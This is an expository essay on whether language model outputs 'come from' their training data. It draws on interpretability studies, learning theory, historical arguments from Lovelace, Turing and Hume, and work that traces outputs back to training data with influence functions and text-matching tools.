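Researchers have come close to working out exactly what a very small network trained on arithmetic has learned, but nobody can yet do this for a model the size of Astra.

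In addition modulo 113, one adds two numbers and subtracts 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 60 + 70 gives 17. The numbers from 0 to 112 give 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) trained a single-layer transformer on about 30 percent of them. The trained network answered nearly all of the other 8,940 correctly. Some of those were training sums with the numbers swapped, but about 6,300 did not appear in the training set in either order.

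Averaging nearby examples can't explain this. Suppose the training set for addition modulo 113 includes 56 + 56 = 112 and 57 + 57 = 1. The sum 56 + 57 lies between them, and averaging their answers gives 56.5, but the correct answer is 0.

The researchers examined the network's parameters and internal activity and found a method that uses circles. First, the network places each number *n* at the angle 2π*kn*/113 on a circle, for some whole number *k*, and represents it by the cosine and sine of that angle. As *n* goes from 0 to 112, these trace out waves, which are called Fourier components. Next, it combines the two inputs with a school formula:

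```
cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B
```

A similar formula gives the sine. The result is the angle for *a* + *b*, and since a full turn on a circle makes no difference, the subtraction of 113 happens by itself. Finally, the network scores each possible answer *c* by how well its angle matches:

```
score(c) = sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)
```

Each cosine is 1 if *c* is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise. A single wave with *k* = 1 would barely distinguish the right answer from its neighbors, because an answer that is off by one would score 0.998. The network in the study used five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five cosines are weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

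To check that the network relied on this method, the researchers removed frequency components from its output. Removing the five key frequencies ruined its answers, while removing all the others slightly improved them. The mathematician Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, writes that the network "discovers the Fourier transform" in order to add.

The training set contained no trigonometry. Each number reached the network as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 57 comes after 56. The data also didn't determine which method the network would learn, since a lookup table and the Fourier method both fit the examples. After about 1,400 passes through the training sums, the network got nearly all of them right but did badly on sums it hadn't been trained on, so it had something like a lookup table. By about 14,000 passes over the same sums, it had learned the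 general Fourier method. A penalty on large parameters, which the researchers had built into the training, favoured that method, and without the penalty the network did not generalise.

The missing answers were therefore "in" the data in roughly the sense that 10 is in the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. The examples follow a rule that determines the other cases, and a learner that favours simple rules can recover that rule. A missing sum can also be computed from three known ones, but combining them requires addition and subtraction modulo 113, which is the ability that recombination was supposed to explain. For example, 56 + 57 equals (56 + 10) + (20 + 57) − (20 + 10).

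### A fact that no document states

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could infer a fact from many documents and then state it. They trained GPT-3.5 further on statements of the distance between known cities and a place called "City 50337". None of the statements identified City 50337. Afterwards, with none of the documents in its prompt, the model could say that City 50337 was Paris and use that to answer other questions about the place.

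A single distance puts the unknown city somewhere on a circle around a known one. A second distance narrows it to at most two points, and a third normally determines which one is correct. None of the documents in the new training data contained the answer, and cutting and pasting from them would not produce it. The model also needed to know where Paris is, which it had learned in pretraining.

In other experiments, the researchers trained models on the results of single coin flips, and the models could then identify whether the coin was biased. Models trained only on inputs and outputs of an unknown function could write the function as code. Performance was unreliable, especially for smaller models and complicated structures, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. Training on the examples worked better than listing them in the prompt, which suggests that the models did much of the combining during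 training.

If this also counts as recombination, with the distances as the pieces, then recombination includes drawing conclusions. A model that "only recombines" could then do much of what people use that phrase to deny.

### Better chess than the players in the data

A language model trained on chess games can play well above the level of every player whose games it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on records of online games by players rated below a set ceiling. With a ceiling of 1000, the model reached a rating of about 1500 when the researchers set the sampling temperature close to zero. The model with a ceiling of 1300 also reached about 1500.

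This happens because different players make different mistakes. Suppose 40 percent of players find the one good move in a position, and the rest split evenly among six bad moves, at 10 percent each. A model that has learned these frequencies and samples at temperature 1 plays the good move 40 percent of the time, like the players. Sampling at temperature 0.5 squares and rescales the probabilities, which raises the good move's share to 0.16/0.22, or about 73 percent. Near temperature zero, the model almost always plays the players' most common move, which here is the good one.

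The advantage adds up over a whole game. A typical player in this example gets ten out of ten such positions right about once in 10,000 games, while the low-temperature model nearly always does. Each of the model's moves may be one that many weak players would choose, but none of those players chooses such moves as consistently.

Voting fails when most players make the same mistake. If 60 percent choose the same bad move and 40 percent find the good one, lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts the good move's share to about 31 percent, and near zero the model almost always plays the bad move. Voting also needs variety in the data. The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not clearly surpass them, which the researchers attributed to less diversity among those players. Nor can voting produce a strong move that hardly any of the players would consider, so this mechanism alone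 won't produce a grandmaster-level model from beginners' games.

The result counts against the third grade of the strong claim as well as the second. The model's moves are a kind of average of the data, which is very close to blending, yet the model plays better than any single contributor. A model that blends its training examples is therefore not limited to their level.

### Valid new strings from examples alone

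All these results concern particular networks, but *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) proves a more general one about learning from examples. In its setting, a "language" is any infinite set of strings. An adversary secretly picks one language from a list that may be infinitely long, and reveals its strings one at a time in any order, so that each eventually appears. After each string, an algorithm has to output a string of its own. The paper shows that a single algorithm can, for every such list, choice of language and order, eventually output only strings that belong to the secret language and have not yet appeared among the examples.

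This was surprising because of older results by Gold and Angluin on a similar game, in which the learner must identify the secret language. *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) recounts that this is impossible even for some simple families of languages. A learner can therefore learn to produce valid new strings without ever identifying the language they belong to.

In a small example, the strings are whole numbers, and the list of languages is all whole numbers, the even numbers, the multiples of 4, the multiples of 8 and so on. The secret language is the even numbers. An obvious method is to pick the first language on the list that fits the examples. This method always picks "all whole numbers", which fits any examples, so it may output 7, which is not in the secret language. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) describes this as getting stuck. Examples rule out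 a language only if it lacks one of them, so they can never rule out a language that contains the whole secret language and more.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm is designed to favour smaller languages. At step *n* it takes the first *n* languages, discards those that conflict with the examples, and goes through the rest in order, keeping each one that is contained in all those before it. It then outputs an unseen string from the last language it kept. After the examples 8, 24 and 16, it has kept the multiples of 4 and might output 12, which is a valid even number. If 6 appears next, the algorithm discards the multiples of 4 and 8 and returns to the even numbers. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) explains that, in general, the secret language is eventually always among those kept. Any language kept after it is a subset of it, so the strings the algorithm outputs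 from that subset also belong to the secret language.

However, the algorithm may keep to a narrow part of the language and leave out many valid strings. *On the Limits of Language Generation* proves that, for most lists of languages, no model in a large class can both produce only valid strings and cover all of them. The guarantee also puts no bound on how many examples the algorithm needs when the list is infinite, though *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) gives a bound for finite lists that depends only on the list.

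For actual language models, the theorem's assumptions matter more than that drawback. Every example in the game is valid, whereas web text is full of errors. "Valid" means only that a string belongs to the language, so valid strings are sure to be true only if the language consists of true statements. The theorem also concerns an algorithm built for this game, and it doesn't show that training a transformer produces anything similar. It does refute the argument that a system can't produce anything valid beyond its examples simply because it learns only from examples. But the algorithm also has a list of candidate languages, and the guarantee holds only if the secret language is on that list.

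## Causal dependence and why it is nearly trivial

The weak claim is consistent with every result described so far. The chess model that outplays everyone in its training set, the network that answers sums it wasn't trained on and the model that infers that City 50337 is Paris all depend causally on their training data. Because the claim fits such different results so easily, it may not be very informative about any of them.

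An exact version of the claim is this: for any output of a trained model, there is some other training set that would have led to a different output, with the same architecture, random seed, prompt and sampling draws. The argument for it starts from the first section's two lines, one for training and one for sampling. Substituting the first into the second gives:

```
output = sample(training(data, architecture, random seed), prompt)
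```

The training data appear on the right-hand side of the formula, but that alone does not show that the output depends on them, because a quantity can appear in a formula without affecting the result. For example, two models trained on different halves of the web would have different parameters, yet both would answer "4" when asked for 2 + 2.

To fill the gap, suppose the other training set is just the word "cheese" repeated a billion times. A model trained on it would almost certainly answer "cheese" to everything. If the original output happened to be "cheese", a training set of "mouse" would do instead. This establishes the weak claim for any network that learns to fit its data, whether the output was a nursery rhyme, a wrong date or the proof of a new theorem, and the same argument works for a spam filter.

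### Why no output could count against it

A lookup table stores every question in its training data together with the answer. Another program might learn rules of inference from the proofs in its training data and use them to prove theorems that nobody had proved before. Different data would change the table's answers and the prover's rules, so the weak claim of causal dependence is true of both. It therefore doesn't help us decide which of the two a given program resembles.

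Under Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of its probabilities under each. Here, "the output depends on the data" has a probability of 1 under both hypotheses, so it leaves the odds unchanged. A correct answer to an unseen question does change them. In addition modulo 113, for example, a lookup table has to guess at any sum it hasn't stored and is right about once in 113 tries, while a program that can add is always right. One correct answer to an unseen sum therefore multiplies the odds in favor of the adding program by 113, and two multiply them by 12,769.

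The small network from the previous section switched from something like a lookup table to a general method while training on the same sums, and the weak claim was true of it at both stages.

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that holds an intelligent conversation by searching a database of all possible exchanges. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give two reasons why language models are not Blockheads: they produce text that is not in their training data, and they can memorise only a limited amount. The full database would also be too large to build, since a table with one row for each possible 20-token prompt would need about 10⁹⁴ rows, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. These facts about storage and novelty cannot be inferred from causal dependence on the training data alone.

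How much an output depends on training is more informative than whether it does. An untrained network with a vocabulary of 50,000 gives any 20-token string a probability of very roughly 1 in 10⁹⁴. If training narrows the choice to ten equally likely tokens at each step, a 20-token sentence the model writes has a probability of 1 in 10²⁰, which is 10⁷⁴ times higher than before training. For a sentence the model has memorised perfectly, the factor is close to 10⁹⁴. The gap between the two factors is evidence of memorisation. But training has raised the probability of both sentences, so the weak claim is true of both.

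### "It is just predicting the next word"

People who use the weak claim to dismiss a model often say that it is "just" doing something, such as predicting the next word or reproducing patterns from its training. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines such arguments. It mainly concerns whether language models have mental states such as beliefs, but its points apply equally to reasoning. Two of its four authors work at Google, which sells language models.

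They argue that an explanation from training makes a mental explanation unnecessary only if accepting one means rejecting the other and the explanation from training is the better of the two.

Explaining a model's output by its training often doesn't compete with explaining it by the model's reasoning. We can explain why somebody left a party by describing their neurons or by saying they were bored, and most people see no conflict. Predicting the next word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a small logic problem. A model trained on many such problems may learn some logic, or it may learn a simpler trick that works on most of them. It was trained to predict the next word in either case, so that fact doesn't show which one it learned.

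Millière and Buckner use the name "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model only predicts tokens, and so cannot reason, because its pretraining rewarded token prediction. They object that the inference ignores post-training and treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does.

Explaining a model's answer by its training is simpler than explaining it by beliefs or reasoning, but Grzankowski and colleagues argue that it is almost uninformative. Their example is the Sally-Anne task, a story in which someone moves an object while its owner is out of the room, and the reader has to say where the owner will look for it. If a model answers correctly because it can represent what other people believe, it should also do well on different problems about belief. Knowing only that the model was trained on a lot of text doesn't let us predict how it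 will do on those problems. They compare this to explaining human behaviour as matter in motion, which can account for any behaviour after it happens but doesn't help predict it.

According to Grzankowski and colleagues, the explanation from training does not predict that the model will fail when someone changes the story slightly. That prediction comes from a different hypothesis, that the model matches superficial patterns. This hypothesis is worth testing, but it goes well beyond the weak claim, because a model could have learned either superficial patterns or a general skill from the same text.

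They also describe a case in which training does undercut a mental explanation. Suppose a model reports that it is having a conscious experience. Its training text contains a great many such reports by people, so we would expect the model to produce them whether or not it was conscious. Its report is therefore poor evidence of consciousness. This seems right, but the argument relies on the data being full of first-person reports of experience, not just on the output depending on the data.

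A second family of arguments is based on the idea that a model has the wrong kind of history for some ability. For example, someone might say that understanding language requires a history of real conversation with other people. This goes beyond the weak claim because it adds a premise about what understanding requires. Grzankowski and colleagues think such premises are contentious, given how young cognitive science is, and that nobody has shown that models fail to learn the relevant skill from text or human feedback. They have shown that the arguments are incomplete, but not that models understand language.

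### Why only nearly trivial

The weak claim rules out some possibilities. Without any training data, a pocket calculator can add and an untrained network can print gibberish. If a language model could do arithmetic before training, its sums might not depend on its training data, and the weak claim might be false of them.

A language model's parameters start out random, and nobody thinks it has any skills at that stage. Whether people are born with some knowledge of language, however, has been disputed for decades. According to the poverty of the stimulus argument, the speech children hear is compatible with many different grammars, yet children reliably arrive at the right one without making the mistakes that the others would lead to. Its supporters conclude that children are born with constraints specific to language. Millière and Buckner point out that the success of language models doesn't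 refute this, since models learn from very different data and far more of it. It is therefore a bold claim that everything a child says comes from what it has heard, whereas the corresponding claim about language models is safe, mainly because engineers start them from random parameters.

The weak claim is also incomplete, because an output depends on more than the training data. Chatbots used to be bad at counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". As Grzankowski and colleagues explain, a model may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", and has no direct access to the letters. The wrong answer depended on the training data in the weak sense, but the main reason for it was how the system splits up text.

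The prompt can matter even more. Suppose neither "snarvel" nor "snarvelled" occurs in the training data, and a user writes, "To snarvel is to search your pockets slowly. Use the word in a sentence about the past." The chatbot replies, "She snarvelled until she found her keys."

Changing one thing at a time shows what the reply depends on. If the user had defined snarvelling as polishing a boot, the table and the waiter would probably have disappeared, so the meaning came from the prompt. With no English in the training data, the model could not have used the definition or added the past-tense ending. Without post-training, it might have continued with more dictionary entries instead of doing as asked. With different random draws, the scene might have been a taxi or a bar. The forum essay *Good Bings copy, great Bings steal* treats the hidden state of the random number generator as one more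 setting of the model, which lets the same prompt produce different replies.

The weak claim is true of the reply about the waiter, since a model trained only on "cheese" would not have written it. But saying that everything the chatbot writes comes from its training data would mislead anyone who wanted to know how it learned what "snarvel" means.

### Widening "training data"

A defender of the claim that everything comes from the training data can respond to "snarvel" by counting the prompt as data too, since it is text that the model received. If the model then looks up a train on a live timetable, the search result can also count as data. So can the random draws, which are numbers fed into the program, and the rewards and self-written text that developers use in some kinds of post-training.

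At this point "data" means anything that affected the output, so the claim is only that every output depends on whatever affected it. That is trivially true, and it is equally true of a novelist or a thermometer, so we learn nothing about language models from it.

If the defender doesn't widen the term, "snarvel" is a counterexample to the claim that everything in an output comes from the training data alone. The defender can fall back on the weak claim that every output depends at least partly on the training data, but that puts no limit on what a model can do. The true versions of the claim therefore don't support the defender's argument.

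Defenders of the claim can reasonably widen "data" to some extent. The strong claim, stated fairly, already counts the prompt alongside the training data, and it remains substantial because it still denies that the model can add anything. But the claim becomes empty if its defender widens the term after each counterexample. As with interpolation, the defender has to say what counts as data before seeing the output.

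The wide version dates back to at least 1964, when Burck (1964) wrote in *Will the computer outwit man?*, a *Fortune* article, that a computer's conclusions are "the logical consequences of the data and program fed into it". This is hard to fault because it covers both the data and the instructions. It also gives no reason to expect the conclusions to be unoriginal, just as following from Euclid's axioms doesn't make his theorems unoriginal.

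### From Lovelace to the checkers program

The best-known precursor of the claim is about instructions rather than training data. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. In the last of them, Note G, she warned readers against exaggerated ideas of its powers. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

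Lovelace thought the engine could produce results that nobody already knew. In Note F she stressed that it could solve a formula nobody had ever worked out, as long as people knew which operations to carry out. Her example was the Moon's orbit, for which astronomers had calculated about 295 coefficients. Only 101 of the published values agreed in both sign and size, and she expected the engine to remove such errors. It would then produce correct numbers that no astronomer had. But she denied that it had any power to anticipate "analytical relations or truths", meaning roughly that it would not discover new mathematics unless somebody had told it how.

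In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replied that Lovelace had described the evidence available to her, which could not show what later machines would do. He answered the objection that a machine can "never do anything really new" by saying that nobody can be certain their own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". He also remarked that machines often surprised him, usually because he had calculated carelessly. He thought the objection rested on the mistaken assumption that a mind which knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences.

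A year later, in the BBC radio talk *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing (1951) found a more exact fault in the argument. Lovelace wrote that the engine can do whatever we know how to order it to perform, and readers are tempted to insert the word "only". Turing agreed that a working machine does only what people order it to do. But he pointed out that people can give orders without knowing what the results will be, just as they can plant a seed without understanding germination. If a program did something interesting that its programmers had not anticipated, he would rather say that the machine "had originated something" than credit all the originality to them. In the terms used here, he accepted that the machine's behaviour depends on its instructions but denied that the programmers' knowledge limits it.

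Turing's 1950 paper also has an analogy from nuclear physics that fits the weak claim. A neutron that enters a small atomic pile causes a disturbance that dies away, while in a large enough pile the disturbance keeps growing. Turing thought most human minds are like the small pile, because an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. If the average is 0.5, and each new idea produces others at the same rate, one idea from outside leads to two in total, counting itself. At 0.9 the total is ten, and at 1 or more the expected total has no limit. Every idea in the chain depends causally on the first, however long the chain gets. Turing asked whether a machine could be like the large pile, and the fact that the first idea came from outside doesn't answer that question.

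In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, rejected the common view that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it. He pointed to IBM's programs for checkers (draughts). Such a program scores each possible move on a fixed list of weighted factors, such as pieces gained and mobility. From time to time it stops playing and uses the record of past games to look for the weights that best match the games it won. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, the program played markedly better than the person who had programmed it.

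Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's checkers program, disagreed in the same journal a few months later. He wrote that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He thought that anyone who denied this had to believe either in magic or that human actions are as mechanical as a machine's.

The two men could have agreed about everything the program did. Samuel supplied the rules, the factors and the method for adjusting the weights, and in that sense everything came from him. But the program used that method to set the weights itself, and it learned to play better than he could. Its behaviour depended entirely on what he supplied and still exceeded his ability, which can be explained without magic or a theory of the human will.

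### Hume's version, about people

A century before Lovelace, the Scottish philosopher David Hume made a similar claim about the human mind in *Of the Origin of our Ideas*, the opening section of a book published in 1739. He called sensations and emotions "impressions" and the fainter images of them that people use in thinking "ideas". He held that all simple ideas derive from simple impressions "which are correspondent to them, and which they exactly represent".

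For Hume, "derive" means that the impression causes the idea and the idea resembles the impression. Complex ideas only have to be built from simple ones. In a later version of the argument, he wrote that the mind's creative power amounts to "compounding, transposing, augmenting, or diminishing" the materials of experience. People who have never seen a golden mountain can imagine one because they know gold and mountains. This is the recombination grade of the strong claim, applied to people. It is better than most modern versions because Hume says what the pieces are, and that an idea that comes from no such impression would refute him.

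Hume then gives a counterexample himself. Suppose a man has seen every shade of blue except one. Someone lays out the others from darkest to lightest, and he notices a gap where two neighbouring shades differ more than the rest. Hume asks whether the man could form an idea of the missing shade from his own imagination, and thinks most people would agree that he could. He then dismisses the case as so singular that it is "scarce worth our observing".

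He may not be able to dismiss the exception so easily. If the man can fill one gap, he could presumably fill another elsewhere in the row, or in a row of greens. If we took away every second shade, there would be about as many exceptions as shades the man had seen.

The case refutes the requirement of resemblance, because the man has had no impression that matches his new idea. It doesn't refute the causal requirement, since he could not have imagined the shade without seeing the shades next to it. A weak claim about people would keep only the causal requirement. Hume's thesis is open to counterexamples because it also requires resemblance. When people defend the claim about language models by falling back on causes alone, they give up the part that made Hume's version interesting.

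### The parity argument

Hume's examples give some support to Sam Altman's retort that people are stochastic parrots too. People depend on experience and inheritance, but nobody concludes from this alone that they cannot reason or create. The same kind of dependence therefore cannot show that models are unable to reason or create.

In his 1950 paper, Turing divided the sources of an adult mind into its initial state at birth, its education and its other experience. He proposed building a machine that resembled a child's mind and then teaching it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". In his comparison, the machine's structure corresponds to heredity and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection.

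Goedecke gives a blunt modern version of this argument in *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?*, saying that people have new ideas by recombining old ones, so humans are "also bounded by their training data". Goedecke's reason is that nobody can have an idea totally separate from everything they have read or experienced. That is a weak claim about dependence, but "bounded" suggests a strong claim about limits. People defending the models can evidently confuse the two as easily as critics can.

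The parity argument shows only that a particular inference is bad. It gives no reason to think that models reason or create. A spam filter's classifications also depend on its training data, and this similarity to people does not make the filter creative. In the best replies, critics therefore accept that both people and models depend on their past, and look for a difference in what they depend on or how they depend on it.

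One such difference is bodily experience. People can learn how pineapple tastes by eating it, and Hume held that nobody can form an accurate idea of the taste otherwise. A model trained on text has only what people have written about it. Turing played down the need for a body, citing Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood, as proof that education needs only some means of two-way communication. But Keller could touch, taste and smell. Her case shows that people can do without particular senses, but leaves open whether a mind could do without all of them. The reply does identify a real difference in the inputs. That difference may well limit what a model can know about pineapples, but it is harder to see why it would prevent a model from proving theorems about prime numbers.

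Another reply is that people have goals and go looking for experience. A comment on *Good Bings copy, great Bings steal* lists things that people use to create knowledge and that language models lacked at the time: continuous, self-directed learning, memory of particular events, control over their own thinking, and senses and limbs for doing experiments. The commenter thought most of these would be fairly easy to add. Some of the gap has since closed, as models that play unfamiliar games choose their own actions and learn from the results. But a model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so what it learns in one conversation is lost before the next unless something saves it. This is an important difference from people, but it depends on how developers build and run these systems, and it could change even if every output still depended on training data.

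The best reply is probably that language models are trained on far more words than any child hears, a difference that Millière and Buckner put at orders of magnitude. A child who hears 30,000 words a day will have heard about 110 million by the age of ten. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as much text. A fluent ten-year-old has therefore gone much further beyond the sentences available to learn from than the model has.

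Defenders of parity can answer that the comparison leaves out most of what helps a child learn, since children also see, hear and touch things all day, and evolution may have equipped their brains to learn language quickly. *Good Bings copy, great Bings steal* also suggests that evolution may have done this, but adds that it cannot have prepared anyone for atomic physics or writing epic poems, so people must also have some more general way of going beyond what shaped them. If defenders of parity count evolution as part of a person's training data, they widen the term in the same way their opponents do.

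The disagreement is now about how much a learner can do with a given amount of data, and how much of that ability was there at the start. Researchers can study this by training small models on about as many words as a child hears and testing which parts of grammar they learn, as Millière and Buckner describe. Whether such a model did much worse than a child or nearly as well, the result would be informative, even though every sentence the model produced would depend on its training data.

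## Tracing an output to particular training data

The weak claim becomes informative when we specify which training data an output depends on. Every answer a model gives depends on some training data, but the claim that a particular answer depends heavily on a particular web page may well be false. Testing such a claim requires a definition of how much an output depends on a given text.

### Removing an example and retraining

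Researchers usually define a training example's influence on an output by comparing two hypothetical models, one trained with the example and one without it, but otherwise trained identically. The influence is the difference between the probabilities the two models assign to the output, usually on a logarithmic scale.

For the toy model in the first section, we can work this out by hand. Its training sentences were *the cat chased the mouse*, *the dog chased the cat* and *the mouse ate the cheese*, and it wrote *the dog chased the cheese* with a probability of 1/36. If we delete the sentence about the cheese or the one about the dog, the probability drops to zero, because the model can no longer write that word. But if we delete *the cat chased the mouse*, "the" occurs only four times, once before each noun, and the probability rises to 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. That sentence had a negative influence,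 because it made the output less likely.

Two of the sentences are each necessary for the output, and the third makes it less likely. It therefore makes little sense to treat influence as a share of a fixed total, with half of the output coming from one sentence and half from another.

Duplicates also make an output harder to trace. If the sentence about cheese occurs twice in the training set, the probability is 1/32, and deleting one copy lowers it only to 1/36. Each copy seems to matter very little, although deleting both would make the output impossible. Much of the web consists of near-copies, so a single page can have almost no influence even when the model could not have written its answer without the information on it.

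### The influence-function approximation

Retraining a large model once for every document is out of the question. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result without retraining. They start from a trained model and calculate what would happen if training had given one example slightly more weight. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, give the formula as:

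```
influence of z on f  =  −∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ)
```

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and L(z, θ) for its error on the training example z, which is the −ln *p* measure from the first section summed over the tokens. The gradient ∇L lists how fast that error would grow as each parameter increased. The quantity to be explained is f, for example the log-probability of an output, and ∇f is its gradient. H, the Hessian, is a table of how sharply the total training error curves around the current parameters. The formula uses its inverse because the same push moves a parameter much farther where the error is nearly flat than where it rises steeply.

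The formula, read from right to left, gives how strongly the example pushes on each parameter, how far the parameters move as a result, and how much that movement changes the output's log-probability.

For example, suppose a model with a single parameter predicts one number, and training on 1, 2, 3 and 10 minimises half the average squared error. The best prediction is the mean, 4. For the example 10, the gradient is 4 − 10 = −6 and the curvature is 1, so its influence on the prediction is 6. Removing one of the four examples reduces its weight by 1/4, so the formula gives a fall of 1.5, to 2.5. The actual prediction after retraining would be 2, the mean of 1, 2 and 3. The estimate misses a quarter of the change because the formula is accurate only for small changes in weight, and 1/4 is large. With 1,000 examples, it would miss only a thousandth.

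Other errors matter more for language models. The formula assumes that training has reached the lowest possible error, but developers normally stop earlier, so researchers use a modified version. The Hessian is also too large to compute directly, with about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 7 billion parameters. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic instead used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers of the network as independent. It covers only the parts of the network that process each token separately, and treats attention, the part that moves information between tokens, as fixed. A training document that mainly affected attention will therefore get a score that is too low.

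The scores also concern the probability of a particular answer, which is not quite the same as whether the model gets questions right. Ruis and colleagues therefore tested the method by retraining a model. When they removed the highest-scoring documents from a small set of post-training data, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model fell significantly more than when they removed the same number at random. It also fell more than when they chose documents by a simpler measure of similarity between gradients. This is decent evidence that the scores identify causes, though nobody can run the same check on pretraining data.

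### Facts and methods

Ruis and colleagues wanted to know whether models solve reasoning problems by retrieving stored answers. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same data. Scoring all of that data for a single question would take about as much computing as pretraining, so they sampled 5 million documents of 512 tokens each.

The researchers gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The factual questions included the height of the tallest mountain and the more obscure question of when the Beinecke Library opened. The reasoning questions were simple maths problems that involved two-step sums such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, or a linear equation. The models wrote out their steps, and the researchers scored each document by its influence on the whole written answer.

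They then searched for the correct answer in the 500 most influential documents for each question, the top 0.01 percent of the sample. For the smaller model, they found it for 55 percent of the factual questions but only 7.4 percent of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30 percent and zero. The researchers think the larger model's factual figure was lower because its questions were more obscure. For the reasoning questions, they counted an answer as found even if its steps were in separate documents, such as 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in another.

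The researchers checked part of the sample and found steps of the solution for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in documents outside the top 500. The model had therefore seen those steps, but the documents containing them made little difference to what it wrote. For the slopes and equations, they found only three such steps, so those answers may have been missing from the sample.

The documents that did rank highly often explained a method. For 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and all 20 with the larger one, the top 100 documents included code or a formula for calculating a slope. One was a JavaScript function that works for any two points. A document's influence on one question also helped predict its influence on others of the same type, such as slope questions with different numbers. This pattern did not appear for most factual questions. It was also mostly absent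 for control questions that looked like the maths problems but needed no reasoning, although some of the pattern seems to come from the way the steps were laid out.

The researchers expected the influence on factual answers to be concentrated in a few documents, but for the larger model, influence was more concentrated for reasoning. They suspect noise may be responsible. For the reasoning question with the most concentrated influence, the most influential document was unrelated to the question.

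The study's main weakness is that it covers only a sample of the pretraining data, which may have missed the documents that matter most for reasoning if those are rare. Ruis and colleagues find this unlikely, since the top documents in the sample were so relevant and it would be odd for a model to need rare documents to subtract small numbers. That seems right for simple arithmetic, but the argument is weaker for harder problems, where the relevant documents may be rare.

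A model's answer about a mountain's height seems to depend on pages that state the height, while its answer to a slope problem seems to depend on pages that explain how to calculate slopes. People who say "it came from the training data" usually mean only the first kind of dependence.

Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, applied influence functions to post-training data. They found that code examples made correct answers to maths problems more likely, and that maths examples did the same for code, although examples from the same subject had the highest influence scores. Hard maths problems helped with both subjects, while easy programming tasks were the most helpful for code.

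The researchers then used this finding to change a training set of 17,000 problems with worked solutions. They replaced its easy maths problems with hard ones and its hard programming tasks with easy ones, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the result. The model scored 20 percent on AIME 2024, a maths competition for strong high-school students, up from 10 percent when trained on the original set. Its score on a programming test rose from 33.8 to 35.3 percent.

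The doubling amounts to only three more correct answers, because AIME 2024 has 30 problems. The opposite change to the data, which should have hurt performance, also raised the AIME score slightly, to 13 percent, though it lowered the programming score to 30 percent. The recommended change made little difference to programming in a model twice as large.

A second test is more convincing because it checked a prediction that could have failed. The training solutions often included a search for another approach after reaching the right answer. The influence scores suggested that these passages helped, though earlier researchers had regarded them as a waste. When Kou and colleagues cut the passages and retrained, accuracy on a larger maths test fell from 77.2 to 73.8 percent.

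### Matching text

Searching the training data for the words of an output takes much less computation. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes all its training data. One of these models was trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

The tool uses an index that lists every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. This puts passages with the same opening words next to each other, so the tool can find the longest match for any point in a response with a single lookup. It keeps the matches that are longest and have the rarest words, and shows up to ten documents for each. Tracing an average response of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds.

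In one example, a model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool found web pages containing the same words. In another, the tool matched the phrase "I'm going on an adventure", from a Tolkien-style story, to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits.

A match of this kind doesn't show that the matching text influenced the output. Many pages give the date of the Space Needle, so removing any one of them probably wouldn't change the model's answer. When a model solved a problem from AIME 2024, the tool found one line of the model's solution in the post-training data, a calculation that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten. The model may have memorized that line, but a model that can do arithmetic could also have worked it out.

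A training document can also influence an output without matching its text. Ruis and colleagues often found the answers to their English questions in Spanish or Portuguese documents, which a search for the exact English words would miss. Exact-match searches can also miss the source of code when programmers rename only the variables. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace was better than a rival method at finding the source of 7-token snippets with renamed variables, but much worse for snippets longer than 15 tokens. Longer snippets contain more renamed variables, each of which breaks the match.

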